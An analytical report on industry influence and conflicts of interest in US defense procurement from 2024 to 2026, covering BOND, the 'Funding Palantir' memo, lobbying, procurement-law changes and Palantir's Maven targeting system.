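Members of the detachment advise the Army for a few weeks a year. Michael Obadal, who helps run it, was a senior director at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, when President Trump nominated him as under secretary of the Army, the service's second-ranking civilian post. The Senate confirmed him in September 2025. Toh and Ayoub write that he oversees the Army's business operations and acquisition strategy, and that he promised to recuse himself from most matters affecting Anduril's finances and to forfeit his remaining stock in the company.

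Giving up the stock removes Obadal's simplest motive to favor Anduril, since he no longer gains when the company's value rises. The recusal is harder to assess. Anduril received $912 million in defense revenue in fiscal year 2025, and the Army has moved a large contract for soldiers' headsets to it from Microsoft. Much of what an under secretary decides about drones, sensors or buying rules will also affect Anduril along with its rivals. A recusal limited to contracts with Anduril would still let him make those decisions, but one that covered them would prevent the Army's chief overseer of acquisition from doing much of his job.

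An older Pentagon memo, the Department of Defense's *Screening Arrangement*, shows how a promise to recuse works in practice. In it, an official with a personal or business relationship with Palantir told colleagues to send every "particular matter" involving the company to the chief of staff instead. If the chief of staff thought the official's participation was important, the two could consult an ethics officer and set the arrangement aside, provided the government's interest outweighed any appearance of impropriety. Such a recusal therefore depends on subordinates who know what to divert and a superior who is willing to leave the official out.

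No public record shows that Obadal has steered a decision toward Anduril. None shows that he has stayed out of such decisions either, but officials rarely publish lists of the meetings they did not attend.

### Business Operators for National Defense

Hegseth announced Business Operators for National Defense, or BOND, in February 2026. It places private-sector executives in the Pentagon's procurement system to find out what slows purchases and suggest fixes. Hegseth said it had engaged more than 100 experts, and that 72 former chief executives, chief operating officers and chief information officers were working alongside the Pentagon's leaders. The goal is 250. These figures appear in *Elite corporate 'patriots' parachute into Pentagon at taxpayers' peril*, a critical article in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy.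 Hegseth named a few of the companies involved, including Microsoft and Tesla, but the Pentagon has not published the full list.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, described the executives as becoming "part and parcel of the work we are doing", according to GovCIO's *War CIO Seeks Private Partners to Help Modernize Acquisition*. The law firm Baker Botts told clients in *Pentagon Recruits Business Operators for National Defense* that the program was a direct channel for industry to help shape policy, and advised companies to look into conflicts of interest before sending anyone.

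For about 30 years, the Pentagon also sent people in the other direction, placing officers in large companies for a year through the Secretary of Defense Executive Fellows program. The officers then proposed reforms. A 2024 Quincy Institute study found that the fellows were more than twice as likely as the average Pentagon official to work later for a military contractor. One who had been at SpaceX urged the government to give more contracts to SpaceX. The study's co-author, who wrote the Responsible Statecraft article, expects BOND to be worse. The comparison behind that forecast has a flaw, because officers who apply for a year in business may already be thinking of a career there. But the fellows' proposals are a reasonable guide to what people recommend after a year inside a company, and most BOND executives have spent far longer in business.

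Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Deputy Secretary Feinberg about BOND in July 2026. She said the Pentagon had requested $88 million for it in fiscal year 2027, and quoted an analyst who found that the launch announcement "did not detail" which ethics screening, disclosure or recusal rules apply. There appeared to be no way to learn who was taking part, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Slams Department of Defense for Turning Over Contracting Office* (2026). Warren also attacked salaries of up to $438,000 for financiers, but those are at the Office of Strategic Capital, a separate body that makes loans and investments. The Pentagon may have ethics rules for BOND that it has not published, and participants who become government employees would come under Section 208 whether or not the Pentagon said so.

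| | AI commission | Detachment 201 | BOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Congress | The Army | The Pentagon's leaders |
| Position of the executives | Part-time commissioners, alongside academics and former officials | Reserve officers who keep their civilian jobs | Current and former executives working with procurement staff |
| How outsiders can check the advice | Published reports, and open meetings from 2020 | Names and a short official summary of subjects | No full list of participants |
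| Conflict rules made public | Conflict-of-interest law, with confidential disclosure | Disclosure, legal review and recusal, described by a spokesman | None at the launch |

The Pentagon also uses BOND to send messages to companies. Feinberg asked large contractors to send board members to the Pentagon for briefings, and some have met officials through the program, according to Breaking Defense's *Feinberg requested defense industry board members for briefing* (2026). Industry sources said he wanted directors to understand how serious the threats to the country were, while he was pressing their companies to spend more of their own money on factories. Byron Callan, an analyst who follows defense companies for investors, thought the contact "a good thing" and expected directors to raise their own concerns in return. He was less sure it would make much difference, since the companies still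 have to earn a return for shareholders.

### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On August 4, 2026, Feinberg signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". He told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its comptroller, who manages the budget, to provide as much as $243.9 million for the company's work until the end of March 2027. He also wanted them to find money, together with the Army, Navy and other services, for the period from then until the end of 2028. His stated reason was that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining "critical munitions and delivery vehicles", and that this was already improving how they worked. DefenseScoop saw the memo and reported its text in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*.

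The memo did not specify which products the money would buy or which part of the budget it would come from. It cited no contract and gave no reason for skipping a competition, according to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*. Federal competition law requires a contracting officer who makes a sole-source award to justify it in writing and certify that the justification is accurate and complete.

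A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department routinely issues similar funding and planning memos for many of its industry partners. The official declined to name another company that had been the subject of such a memo through BOND, or to say what the money would buy. Palantir did not respond to a request for comment.

The routine explanation may be right, since deputy secretaries do tell subordinates to find money for things, and a direction to find funds is not a contract. According to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*, Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted that the memo could be a request for ideas. But he thought it left out the competition law because its writers either did not know about the requirement or saw no need to restate it. The article calls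 the memo a draft, but DefenseScoop reported that Feinberg had issued it. The Pentagon could settle the argument by releasing a few of the other memos.

The written justification, which The Next Web expects to be the real test, may turn out to be a weak one. In 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir that consolidated 75 contracts and allows up to $10 billion of purchases over ten years, and other parts of the Pentagon can order through it. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists one such order, for trial licenses at the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks. The reason recorded for having no competition is that only one company can provide the product, which is nearly always true of a named company's own software. Before they name a supplier, officials have to ask the harder question of whether the military needs that software or could get the same result another way.

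The 1994 law that Palantir enforced in court was meant to make officials ask that question. But in 2026, Palantir is the established supplier. A competitor that thinks it could find bottlenecks in missile production just as well could protest only if it showed a direct economic interest in a particular purchase, and the memo did not describe one.

BOND's role in the memo is better documented than most kinds of influence. Two sources told DefenseScoop that BOND had influenced the instruction, and the Pentagon official said it "reflects our broader operational-level engagements" hosted by BOND. So advice or discussion in a program full of business executives preceded an order to spend up to $243.9 million with one company, Palantir. The public does not know which executives took part, whether any had ties to Palantir, or whether they compared Palantir with any alternatives.

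There is little evidence of a personal motive. Feinberg's financial disclosures list no Palantir holding, and his former firm, Cerberus, does not appear to own a stake. At least 100 administration officials have some investment in the company, and President Trump reported one of at least $1 million. Those holdings create an appearance of favor across the government, but they are weak evidence of who wrote this memo or why. Defense One reported that about half of the $3.2 billion federal agencies have committed to Palantir since 2024 came through contracts without competition, so the company was already getting substantial business this way before BOND existed.

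### The consultants and the official who oversees BOND

BOND's deputy director, David Alfonso, reports to George Kollitides, who runs the Economic Defense Unit that Feinberg set up in 2026. Kollitides led the defense business at Cerberus from 2003 to 2012, when Feinberg was running the firm, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New DoD leader connected to firm that trained Khashoggi's killers*. He was later a partner at another private equity firm, Alvarez & Marsal Capital. His unit has been recruiting financiers to invest $200 billion in American companies it considers critical to national security. A pitch to recruits promised "unmatched access to top-level government officials and privileged information flow". Officials have to offer people from finance something to recruit them, but conflict-of-interest rules exist to protect inside information about government purchases.

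In October 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Alvarez & Marsal Federal, a consulting affiliate of Kollitides' old private equity firm, had received a $67 million contract shortly after he arrived at the Pentagon. In June 2026 the consultancy received a second contract, without competition, for $281 million to advise his own office. A securities filing that April still listed him as a senior adviser to the private equity firm, though he had been at the Pentagon for months. He left the firm after ProPublica began asking about his financial ties (Davis and Faturechi 2026, *The Pentagon Gave $350 Million in Contracts to a Firm Closely Tied*).

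The Pentagon signed both deals under a method it often uses for experimental weapons prototypes, apparently the other transaction agreement. Experts told ProPublica that it was extraordinary to buy consulting this way without competition. However, HigherGov lists a December 2025 agreement with the same consultancy as competed. That agreement covers work to raise missile output and is worth up to $39.8 million. If it was the start of the first deal, the consultancy may have won its initial Pentagon work through competition and received later work without it. The connection is uncertain because the amounts differ.

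Raw Story's *Trump’s billionaire Pentagon deputy defiant after he's confronted with corruption claims* (2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report on the consultancy's work from a day earlier, which carried the main replies. Feinberg told the Journal that there was "a big shortage in the department of capable operators", and that the Pentagon's acquisition staff were terrific but not manufacturing people. A spokeswoman for the consultancy said it was proud to serve clients at every level of government. The private equity firm said that its staff and the consultancy's staff have no role in running each other's business.

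Feinberg's argument about skills is plausible, and RAND made a similar one about the Army in 2012. But some Pentagon officials told the Journal that the consultants partly duplicated existing work. The department already has a team for raising arms production and an office with thousands of employees working in contractors' factories. Others asked why taxpayers should pay to improve contractors' production lines when the contractors could do so themselves. These objections would apply even if Kollitides had never worked for a related firm.

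The recorded dates and the securities filing show that Kollitides was still connected to one Alvarez & Marsal firm at about the time its affiliate was becoming his office's adviser. That is more than the appearance of a conflict of interest. Whether it broke the law depends on details such as whether the firm still paid him, whether it could gain from the affiliate's contract, and what part he played in the award. The two firms are managed separately, but this helps show that his firm could not gain from the contract only if they also keep their profits separate.

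Pete Guinto, one of Feinberg's senior deputies, recently left the Pentagon to join the consultancy. The rules on former officials restrict his contact with former colleagues more than the advice he can give at the consultancy. The Pentagon has also hired McDermott Will & Schulte, the law firm that represents Cerberus, to help negotiate deals. The firm said that federal ethics officials review the work and that it would step aside from any transaction involving a Cerberus affiliate.

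When he took office, Feinberg gave up his stake in Cerberus by placing it in an irrevocable trust for his adult children. Section 208 does not count their interests, just as it did not count those of Druyun's adult daughter. A Cerberus spokesman said Feinberg has no role in running the firm. Companies in which Cerberus invests have won Pentagon contracts since he arrived, though some might have won them under any deputy secretary.

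An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would require certain contractors that advise the Pentagon on transactions to list their financial interests in any company that could benefit, including shares, options and rights to part of an investment fund's profits. They would file the list with an ethics official before starting work and update it within ten business days of any important change.

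## Lobbying and the rewriting of procurement law, 2024–2026

The "Funding Palantir" memo drew criticism because it gave no reason for skipping a competition. By the time Feinberg signed it, the Pentagon and Congress had spent more than a year loosening the rules on requirements, prices and competition for many other purchases. Technology companies and their investors had campaigned for much of this loosening. Some people with nothing to sell also wanted parts of it, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved.

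### The companies' case

On October 31, 2024, Palantir's Shyam Sankar published "The Defense Reformation", an essay with 18 theses modeled on Martin Luther's. Three months later he attached it to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2025). Palantir calls itself the first software prime contractor, according to Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024), so Sankar was proposing rules for a market that his company hoped to lead.

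Sankar's main complaint was that the Pentagon is a monopsony, the only buyer of most weapons. It can therefore impose long lists of requirements, and its suppliers learn to please it instead of improving their products. Many of its contracts are also "cost-plus", meaning that the Pentagon pays a company's costs plus a fee, which gives the company little reason to finish early or cheaply. As evidence of the damage, Sankar cited the share of major weapons spending that goes to companies specializing in defense, which has risen from 6 percent before the Berlin Wall fell to 86 percent now. Only five of the 51 large contractors of the early 1990s remain.

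These figures also fit a simpler explanation than Sankar's. The Cold War had ended, and in 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, warned contractors to plan for much lower spending. Companies with other customers had good reason to leave a shrinking market whatever its rules were. Sankar's best example of what commercial methods can do is SpaceX, which by his account developed a rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion. But SpaceX also sells launches to private customers, who can judge the price and reliability, while software for choosing military targets has no such customers.

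The reformers' stronger evidence comes from outside the industry. Two courts found that the Army had failed to consider existing products before planning to develop its own. Howell and colleagues found that the Air Force's narrowly worded competitions mostly helped small firms win more awards from the same program. The old rules did slow some purchases and favor firms that already knew how to work with them.

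Other companies made similar demands. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Anduril published a 7,000-word plan to bring Pentagon purchasing closer to commercial practice, and that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is putting more than $1 billion into defense technology, argued that the current system shut out innovative founders. Venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. These investors need their companies to win production contracts within a few years, so they gain from faster buying whether or not the product meets a need.

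Nearly all the proposals were about how the military should buy, and the companies treated its need for their kind of product as settled. In *Statement by Shyam Sankar* (2024), prepared for a House committee, Sankar wrote that the country was "long past debating" whether software and AI were essential to deterring its enemies. That may be true of software in general, but a particular program may still not be worth buying.

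### The demands and the new rules

In March 2025 Hegseth made other transaction agreements a default way to buy software. He paired them with "commercial solutions openings", in which the Pentagon describes a problem and companies pitch products to solve it. President Trump ordered a wider overhaul in April, and Hegseth presented it on November 7 as the Acquisition Transformation Strategy. Congress was working on its own version, and both armed services committees had approved drafts of the 2026 defense authorization act by mid-July (Shane 2025, *House panel advances DOD policy bill with sweeping acquisition reforms*). The act became law in December.

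The table compares Sankar's theses with what the Pentagon and Congress had done by October 2026. The numbers in brackets are thesis numbers.

| What Sankar wanted | What happened | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Military services and programs compete with one another (1, 7) | Not met. The Pentagon wants more competition among companies, not services | A 2022 Pentagon report documented mergers among suppliers, which is a different problem |
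| No cost-plus contracts for 95 percent of purchases (2) | Partly met. Officials must look first for commercial products, which they may not buy on cost-plus terms | Gates criticized the fees on Future Combat Systems |
| Ability to move money in two months, not two years (3) | Promised, but much of it depends on Congress | A commission set up by Congress proposed more flexible budgeting in March 2024 |
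| Program leaders stay in their jobs longer (4) | Promised, after a review of career paths | The Pentagon's own policy, which it often ignored |
| Fewer formal requirements, and power to change them for those who deliver the system (5, 6) | Largely met. The Pentagon abolished JCIDS, and portfolio executives can trade requirements | A review ordered by Congress found that the system needed modernizing |
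| Commands that fight wars get money to buy for themselves (8) | Not met | Argued from market theory |
| Looser export and drone rules, so that military technology can build civilian industries (9) | Partly met, through faster arms sales to allies | Argued from past successes such as GPS |
| Large contractors earn commercial revenue and pay for their own research (10, 11) | Not met | Patent data suggest that large contractors have become less innovative than similar firms |
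| Small-business programs judged by how many firms grow (12) | Partly met. The Pentagon wants to use these programs to attract private investment | Howell and colleagues' results on open competitions |
| Obedience to the law that prefers commercial products (13) | Met on paper, as the default approach | The 1994 law and two federal courts |
| Emphasis on the rate of production, not stockpiles (14) | Largely met, through longer contracts and more money | The rate at which Ukraine used up ammunition |
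| No government blueprints for how systems fit together, and trust in contracts to prevent lock-in (15, 16) | Mostly rejected. The Pentagon plans common standards and wants the data it needs for repairs | Toh and Ayoub warn against relying on a handful of large firms |
| Easier access to clearances and classified networks (17) | Not among the main reforms, though officials are to meet companies more often | Sankar cites Palantir's own 20-year wait |
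| Troops who can code (18) | Not among the main reforms | Argued from the importance of software |

Independent reviewers had also supported most of the demands that did best. Palantir therefore looks more like a prominent member of an existing movement than the author of the reforms. Sankar's essay and the Department of War strategy both lament the consolidation of 51 large contractors into five, but that figure comes from a 2022 Pentagon report, so the overlap does not show that officials copied the essay. Sankar also praised a reform bill by Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, who had reached similar conclusions.

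The demands that failed would have taken money from powerful institutions. Giving money to the fighting commands would have taken it from the services, and making large contractors pay for their own research would have cut their income. Sankar also wanted companies to bear their losses, but the Pentagon plans to encourage private investment with purchase guarantees, cheap loans and loan guarantees, so taxpayers would share those losses.

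The large contractors gained most from the emphasis on production. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, lists $40.6 billion for new multi-year contracts covering nine kinds of missiles and rockets. Lockheed Martin and RTX are the main contractors for all nine. The same bill includes $1.9 billion for munitions from new entrants.

The Pentagon also included changes that Sankar's essay had not mentioned, such as less central oversight of testing and a penalty for some companies that protest a contract award. An incumbent contractor often keeps working and earning a profit while the GAO considers its protest. The Pentagon wants Congress to let it take back that profit if the GAO dismisses the protest as baseless, an idea the GAO had suggested in testimony. The penalty would not have affected Palantir in 2016, because Palantir was a newcomer with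 a strong case.

### The 2027 act

The 2027 defense authorization act was still unfinished in October 2026. The House passed its version on July 22, 216 to 212, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier. Like House Democrats, they objected mainly to the war in Iran. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill. The fate of the procurement rules therefore depended largely on disputes over other issues.

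Lobbying continued on both sides. In February, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) had asked the committees to strengthen the rules on pricing data, conflicts of interest and the right to repair. By September it judged that one or both chambers had made notable progress on six of its eight requests. One request was to tighten the Nunn-McCurdy law, which the Pentagon sidestepped on Future Combat Systems. The House bill adopted two of POGO's three proposed changes to the law, but the Senate bill did not address it. In early October the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sent the leaders of both committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

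### Who must show their costs

In 1962 Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act after learning that contractors, mostly in defense, had been overcharging the government. When only one company can supply something, officials have no rival bids to compare and do not know the company's costs. The law therefore requires the company to hand over its cost and pricing data, such as labor costs and recent sales, and certify that the data are "accurate, complete and current". If the data turn out to be wrong, the government is entitled to a lower price.

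Congress has narrowed this duty in several ways. The simplest was to raise the contract value above which it applies, from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million in 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub. Inflation alone would have brought it to only about $1 million. A sole supplier that offered the Pentagon a $9 million batch of spare parts in 2024 would normally have had to certify its costs, but it no longer has to. Officials can still ask for figures, but without certification they lose the clear right to a refund if the figures are false.

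A high threshold also gives companies a reason to divide one large order into several small ones. Toh and Ayoub give the example of TransDigm, an aircraft parts maker that avoided certification on 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019, when the threshold was much lower than today's, and made $20.8 million in excess profit.

The second exception covers commercial products. In the 1990s Congress extended it to products merely "of a type" that the public customarily uses. This allowed the Air Force to treat its refueling tankers as commercial. After the Pentagon classified Honeywell's engine for the Chinook helicopter as commercial, the company doubled the price.

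The Pentagon has applied the same exception to licenses for Palantir's Maven targeting software and to Anduril's autonomous vessels. Palantir sells related tools to companies that manage supply chains, and Anduril describes its vessels as built from off-the-shelf parts. But few civilian customers need software that handles classified data or a boat that carries weapons, so the prices of those tools and parts are little help to an official judging what the military version should cost.

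Once the Army decides that a product is commercial, it gives up its right to see certified costs, a consequence that was easy to miss in Palantir's lawsuit. Hegseth's 2025 order extends this effect, because everything officials buy through a commercial solutions opening counts as commercial by definition.

The third exception covers "nontraditional defense contractors", meaning companies that have not, in the past year, held a contract fully covered by the government's special cost accounting standards. Commercial sales do not come under those standards, so a company of any size can sell the Pentagon hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of commercial software and still qualify.

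Critics of the certification rules argue that quantifying costs such as software development and staff training takes so much paperwork that new companies stay away. The Pentagon blames the 1962 act for slow contracts and intends to rely more on competition. Toh and Ayoub reply that the law asks only for costs that a company already tracks, and that the government reimburses the cost of complying.

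The critics have a point about software. Almost all of its cost goes into writing it, and another copy costs next to nothing, so a cost breakdown is little help in judging what a license is worth. That argument does not apply to spare parts, where overcharging has been best documented. Competition also does not solve the problem when a military already depends on one supplier's software. That is when the Pentagon most needs pricing information, and the new rules make it less likely to get any.

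### Other transactions, from $1.8 billion to $18 billion

NASA first used other transaction agreements in the 1950s, when it was trying to catch up with the Soviet Union in space. Congress let the Pentagon try them in 1989, mainly to work with universities and other partners that would not accept ordinary contracts. The agreements remained a minor tool until Congress added fewer than 150 words to the 2016 defense authorization act, allowing a company with a successful prototype to move straight to a production deal.

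According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist in the Pentagon's new Silicon Valley office (now the Defense Innovation Unit), was the first to see what this meant. She paired the agreements with commercial solutions openings. Because the Pentagon regards an opening as a competition, the winner can move to production without competing again. The office signed agreements in months instead of years, and others copied its approach.

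Pentagon spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures cited by Toh and Ayoub. The number of awards rose from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024. Spending on follow-on production, which is meant to help companies get through the "valley of death" between prototype and production, nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024, but only to $2.2 billion. Most of the money still goes to other work, mainly prototypes.

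Companies asked for more of these agreements. Eric Schmidt praised them to a House committee in 2018 and, as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, recommended them in 2019. Sankar and a coalition of software companies pressed senators about them in 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz promoted them in 2025. But Congress had made the decisive change before any of this, and a government employee had worked out how to use it. Industry's advocacy probably did less to create this useful exception than to make it the default.

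Toh and Ayoub write that most of the money has gone to large traditional contractors rather than small newcomers, because the definition of "nontraditional" is so broad that the large contractors often qualify. A large contractor can also meet the rules by giving a nontraditional partner a significant part of the work. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Palantir compete for the same awards as start-ups.

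The agreements are also exempt from the pricing law, and they often let the company keep more of the rights to technology that the government paid it to develop. It is unclear how far a losing company can challenge an award in court, so a newcomer that now wants to challenge Palantir may not have the remedy that Palantir used against the Army in 2016.

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Obama, encouraged the agreements in some cases but warned that a badly written one makes it very hard to hold a contractor to account. Officials lack the records to test whether the benefits outweigh that risk. The Pentagon's Inspector General found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many agreements it had, what they were worth or which had led to production. In September 2025 the GAO found the data still inadequate. The public cannot check either, because the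 agreements do not appear in the database normally used to look up federal contracts.

### The right to repair

A military that buys a vehicle or an aircraft does not always get everything needed to repair it. The manufacturer may keep the technical drawings, diagnostic software and detailed manuals, so troops have to send parts away or wait for a company technician. Maintenance can last for decades, and a manufacturer with no competitors for that work can charge a great deal. "Right to repair" laws would require companies to provide the information and tools that military mechanics need.

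The Pentagon has disagreed with many of its suppliers about who should be able to repair its equipment. One aim of its November 2025 strategy is to own "the operator's manual" for its systems so that its own mechanics can repair them. In 2025 the House and Senate each included a repair provision in its version of the 2026 defense authorization act. Trade associations for defense contractors lobbied against both provisions, and the final act contained neither.

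Contractors may reasonably refuse to hand over drawings of designs they developed with their own money, because rivals could copy them. If the law forces them to, they may raise their prices or decide not to sell to the military, and the newcomers that reformers want to attract can most easily decide not to sell. The Pentagon can already buy the rights to such drawings when it signs a contract, but in the past it often failed to do so and then had to negotiate with a company that had no competitors.

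The right-to-repair provisions returned in the next year's bill. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, that would give the Pentagon access to critical technical data for maintenance. Harrigan announced, "We got right to repair done" (Ripon Advance, *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). His claim was premature, since the previous year's provisions had got further than his before they were dropped in the final negotiations.

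The 2025 defeat is the clearest sign in this period that contractors can stop a rule they dislike, since both chambers and the Pentagon had backed some version of the idea. The defeat is not proof, because the negotiators worked in private and may have found the two provisions hard to reconcile.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Older and newer contractors differ much less in lobbying than in sales. The table uses figures from Toh and Ayoub, and its last column is the first column divided by the third.

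| Company | Lobbying in 2025 | Change since 2020 | Defense revenue, fiscal year 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defense revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | Slightly lower | $76 billion | $0.15 |
| RTX | $10.6 million | Slightly lower | $35 billion | $0.30 |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | About double | $903 million | $4.87 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | About triple | $912 million | $1.86 |

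The comparison is rough because companies lobby on many subjects, and Palantir also sells to civilian agencies and private businesses. Young companies also spend in the hope of future contracts, while Lockheed is protecting existing programs. Still, the newer companies are clearly investing in politics ahead of their sales.

The nine AI companies studied by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and their employees increased their contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. In August 2025, AI investors and companies created Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Its backers include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.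 Meta announced a super PAC of its own. Some OpenAI employees have since supported the Guardrails Alliance, an opposing committee that wants stronger regulation.

These committees are mainly interested in AI regulation, not military purchasing, so their spending can't be counted as defense lobbying. But a senator who owes an election partly to AI investors may also vote on the defense budget. The investors modeled their committees on one funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 that committee spent heavily against two candidates who favored stricter rules for the industry, and both lost.

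Jobs are another source of influence. The large contractors have long spread production of major weapons across many congressional districts, and the tanker lease had strong supporters in the state where Boeing built the 767. Anduril, which is based in California, has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans others in Ohio and Rhode Island. It may simply need the space and workers, but the factories also give those states' senators and representatives a reason to protect its programs.

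In addition to the executives in Detachment 201 and BOND, some investors now advise the Pentagon directly. In the summer of 2026 it appointed 15 members to its Defense Policy Board, including Andreessen, the defense investor Blake Masters and Theo Wold of Palantir.

### What connections are worth

Comparing companies' lobbying with their contracts proves little about whether lobbying wins contracts, since a company with many contracts has more money to lobby with and more to lose. Economists therefore look for events that create or break a political connection for reasons unrelated to a company's products.

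In *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Review of Financial Studies, 2021), Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Denes and Ran Duchin used the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians to test whether political connections help firms. If a connection helps a firm, its contracts should go less well once the politician is gone. They found that connected firms tended to bid low and then renegotiate successfully for more money, later deadlines and better incentives. The advantage thus came largely after the award, when the firms no longer faced competing bidders. The data cover federal contracts of many kinds, not just military ones.

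Under the new rules, portfolio executives have more power to change requirements and move money while a program is under way. This should help an honest manager drop a feature that does not work, as managers of Future Combat Systems wanted to do. It also gives a well-connected supplier more chances to improve its terms, and officials will find this harder to notice because they will have less cost data.

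Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser's *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Journal of Public Economics, 2014) examined the share prices of companies whose executives or directors were appointed to senior Pentagon posts requiring Senate approval, under six administrations. It estimated how each share would have moved with the rest of the market, and treated any difference around the announcement as the effect of the appointment. Shares rose more than expected, especially for top posts and for announcements that investors had not foreseen. Competitors' shares showed no such rise, which makes it unlikely that investors were only reacting to good news for the whole industry. Share prices also rose when companies hired former officials.

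Share prices reflect what investors believe, and investors may be wrong. When a company's former executive joins the Pentagon, investors may expect favoritism, or they may expect the Pentagon to understand the company better, which might leave the military better off. They may also take the appointment as a sign that the company is well run. The study's design cannot separate these explanations.

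Neither study can show that a requirement was wrong. Brogaard and colleagues observed prices, deadlines and incentives, and Luechinger and Moser observed share prices. To judge a requirement, researchers would need to know what the troops lacked, what else could have filled the gap and how well the purchase filled it. The Army might badly need a radar even if a connected firm overcharges for it, and a fair competition might still end in the purchase of something useless.

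Contractor influence and poor procurement decisions can occur separately. Boeing's connections helped it with the tanker lease, but the Air Force eventually needed new tankers and bought them from Boeing after a competition. The Army's own planners conceived Future Combat Systems before Boeing had a contract to defend. A search for unusual lobbying or well-placed former executives would therefore have missed the program's main mistake.

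## The Maven targeting system, 2017–2026

The Maven Smart System, supplied mainly by Palantir, is software that US forces use to find targets, choose weapons to attack them and track the results. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts review drone video. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record. There is good evidence that troops like the software, but it is much less clear whether officials compared it with rival products before the military came to depend on it.

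### From drone video to a targeting map

US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than the military had trained analysts to watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office and once led Project Maven, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts typically spent 16-hour days looking for tiny anomalies in the footage.

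In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense set up a team to automate part of this work. Officials could easily confirm the need by counting the hours of unwatched video, without relying on a company's account.

Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested its work on military AI. Palantir replaced it soon afterward and has been the main industry partner since. The project survived Google's departure, probably because few units relied on the software yet.

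Between September 2018 and February 2020, the Maven team and the Army awarded three contracts to ECS Federal, one to MORSE Corporation and a research agreement to Carnegie Mellon University for Project Maven. Officials monitored all five properly but did not document their methods, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). Palantir was not among the recipients, although it may have been a subcontractor. The Inspector General set out to review how officials managed the contracts, not how accurately the software recognized objects.

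Meanwhile, the team came to see a broader need. Image-recognition models could find objects in video, but analysts still had to carry the results between eight unconnected screens and a set of PowerPoint slides. The team therefore sent engineers to sit with military users, study how they worked and build tools around them. Engineers who work this way learn things that no written specification would contain, but they also tend to notice the problems that their own software can solve. In this way, a project to label video became a project to run the whole targeting process in one place.

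In 2022 the Pentagon divided Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over the image-recognition models. The AI office, then called the Chief Digital and AI Office, managed the text-based functions and paid for the Smart System's licenses. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council had supported handing Maven to a permanent owner, but that October an official said Congress was holding up the transition (Demarest 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The agency's part became a program of record in 2023, but the Smart System did not, a distinction that *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) also draws.

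### How a detection becomes a target

Stanley demonstrated the Smart System in public in March 2026. If a drone films a missile launcher, for example, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The software gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and shows it on one map. In 2024, the command that runs US operations in the Middle East was drawing on 179 sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites.
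2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around the launcher.
3. An analyst checks the label and, with a few clicks, turns the box into a "detection" and passes it on to the people planning strikes.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack the launcher by how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they have.
5. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

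Language models let Maven users ask questions about documents and request possible courses of action. Maven has relied on Anthropic's Claude for this, which the Pentagon planned to remove from all classified work by October 2026, according to Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

People make the decisions in steps 3 and 5. Partly for this reason, CSIS concludes that the software can speed up targeting without reducing rigor. But CSIS bases this conclusion on the system's design and cites no measurement of how often analysts approve a wrong label. An analyst who checks several hundred boxes in a shift may look at each one less carefully than one who checks ten.

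### What the military owns and what it licenses

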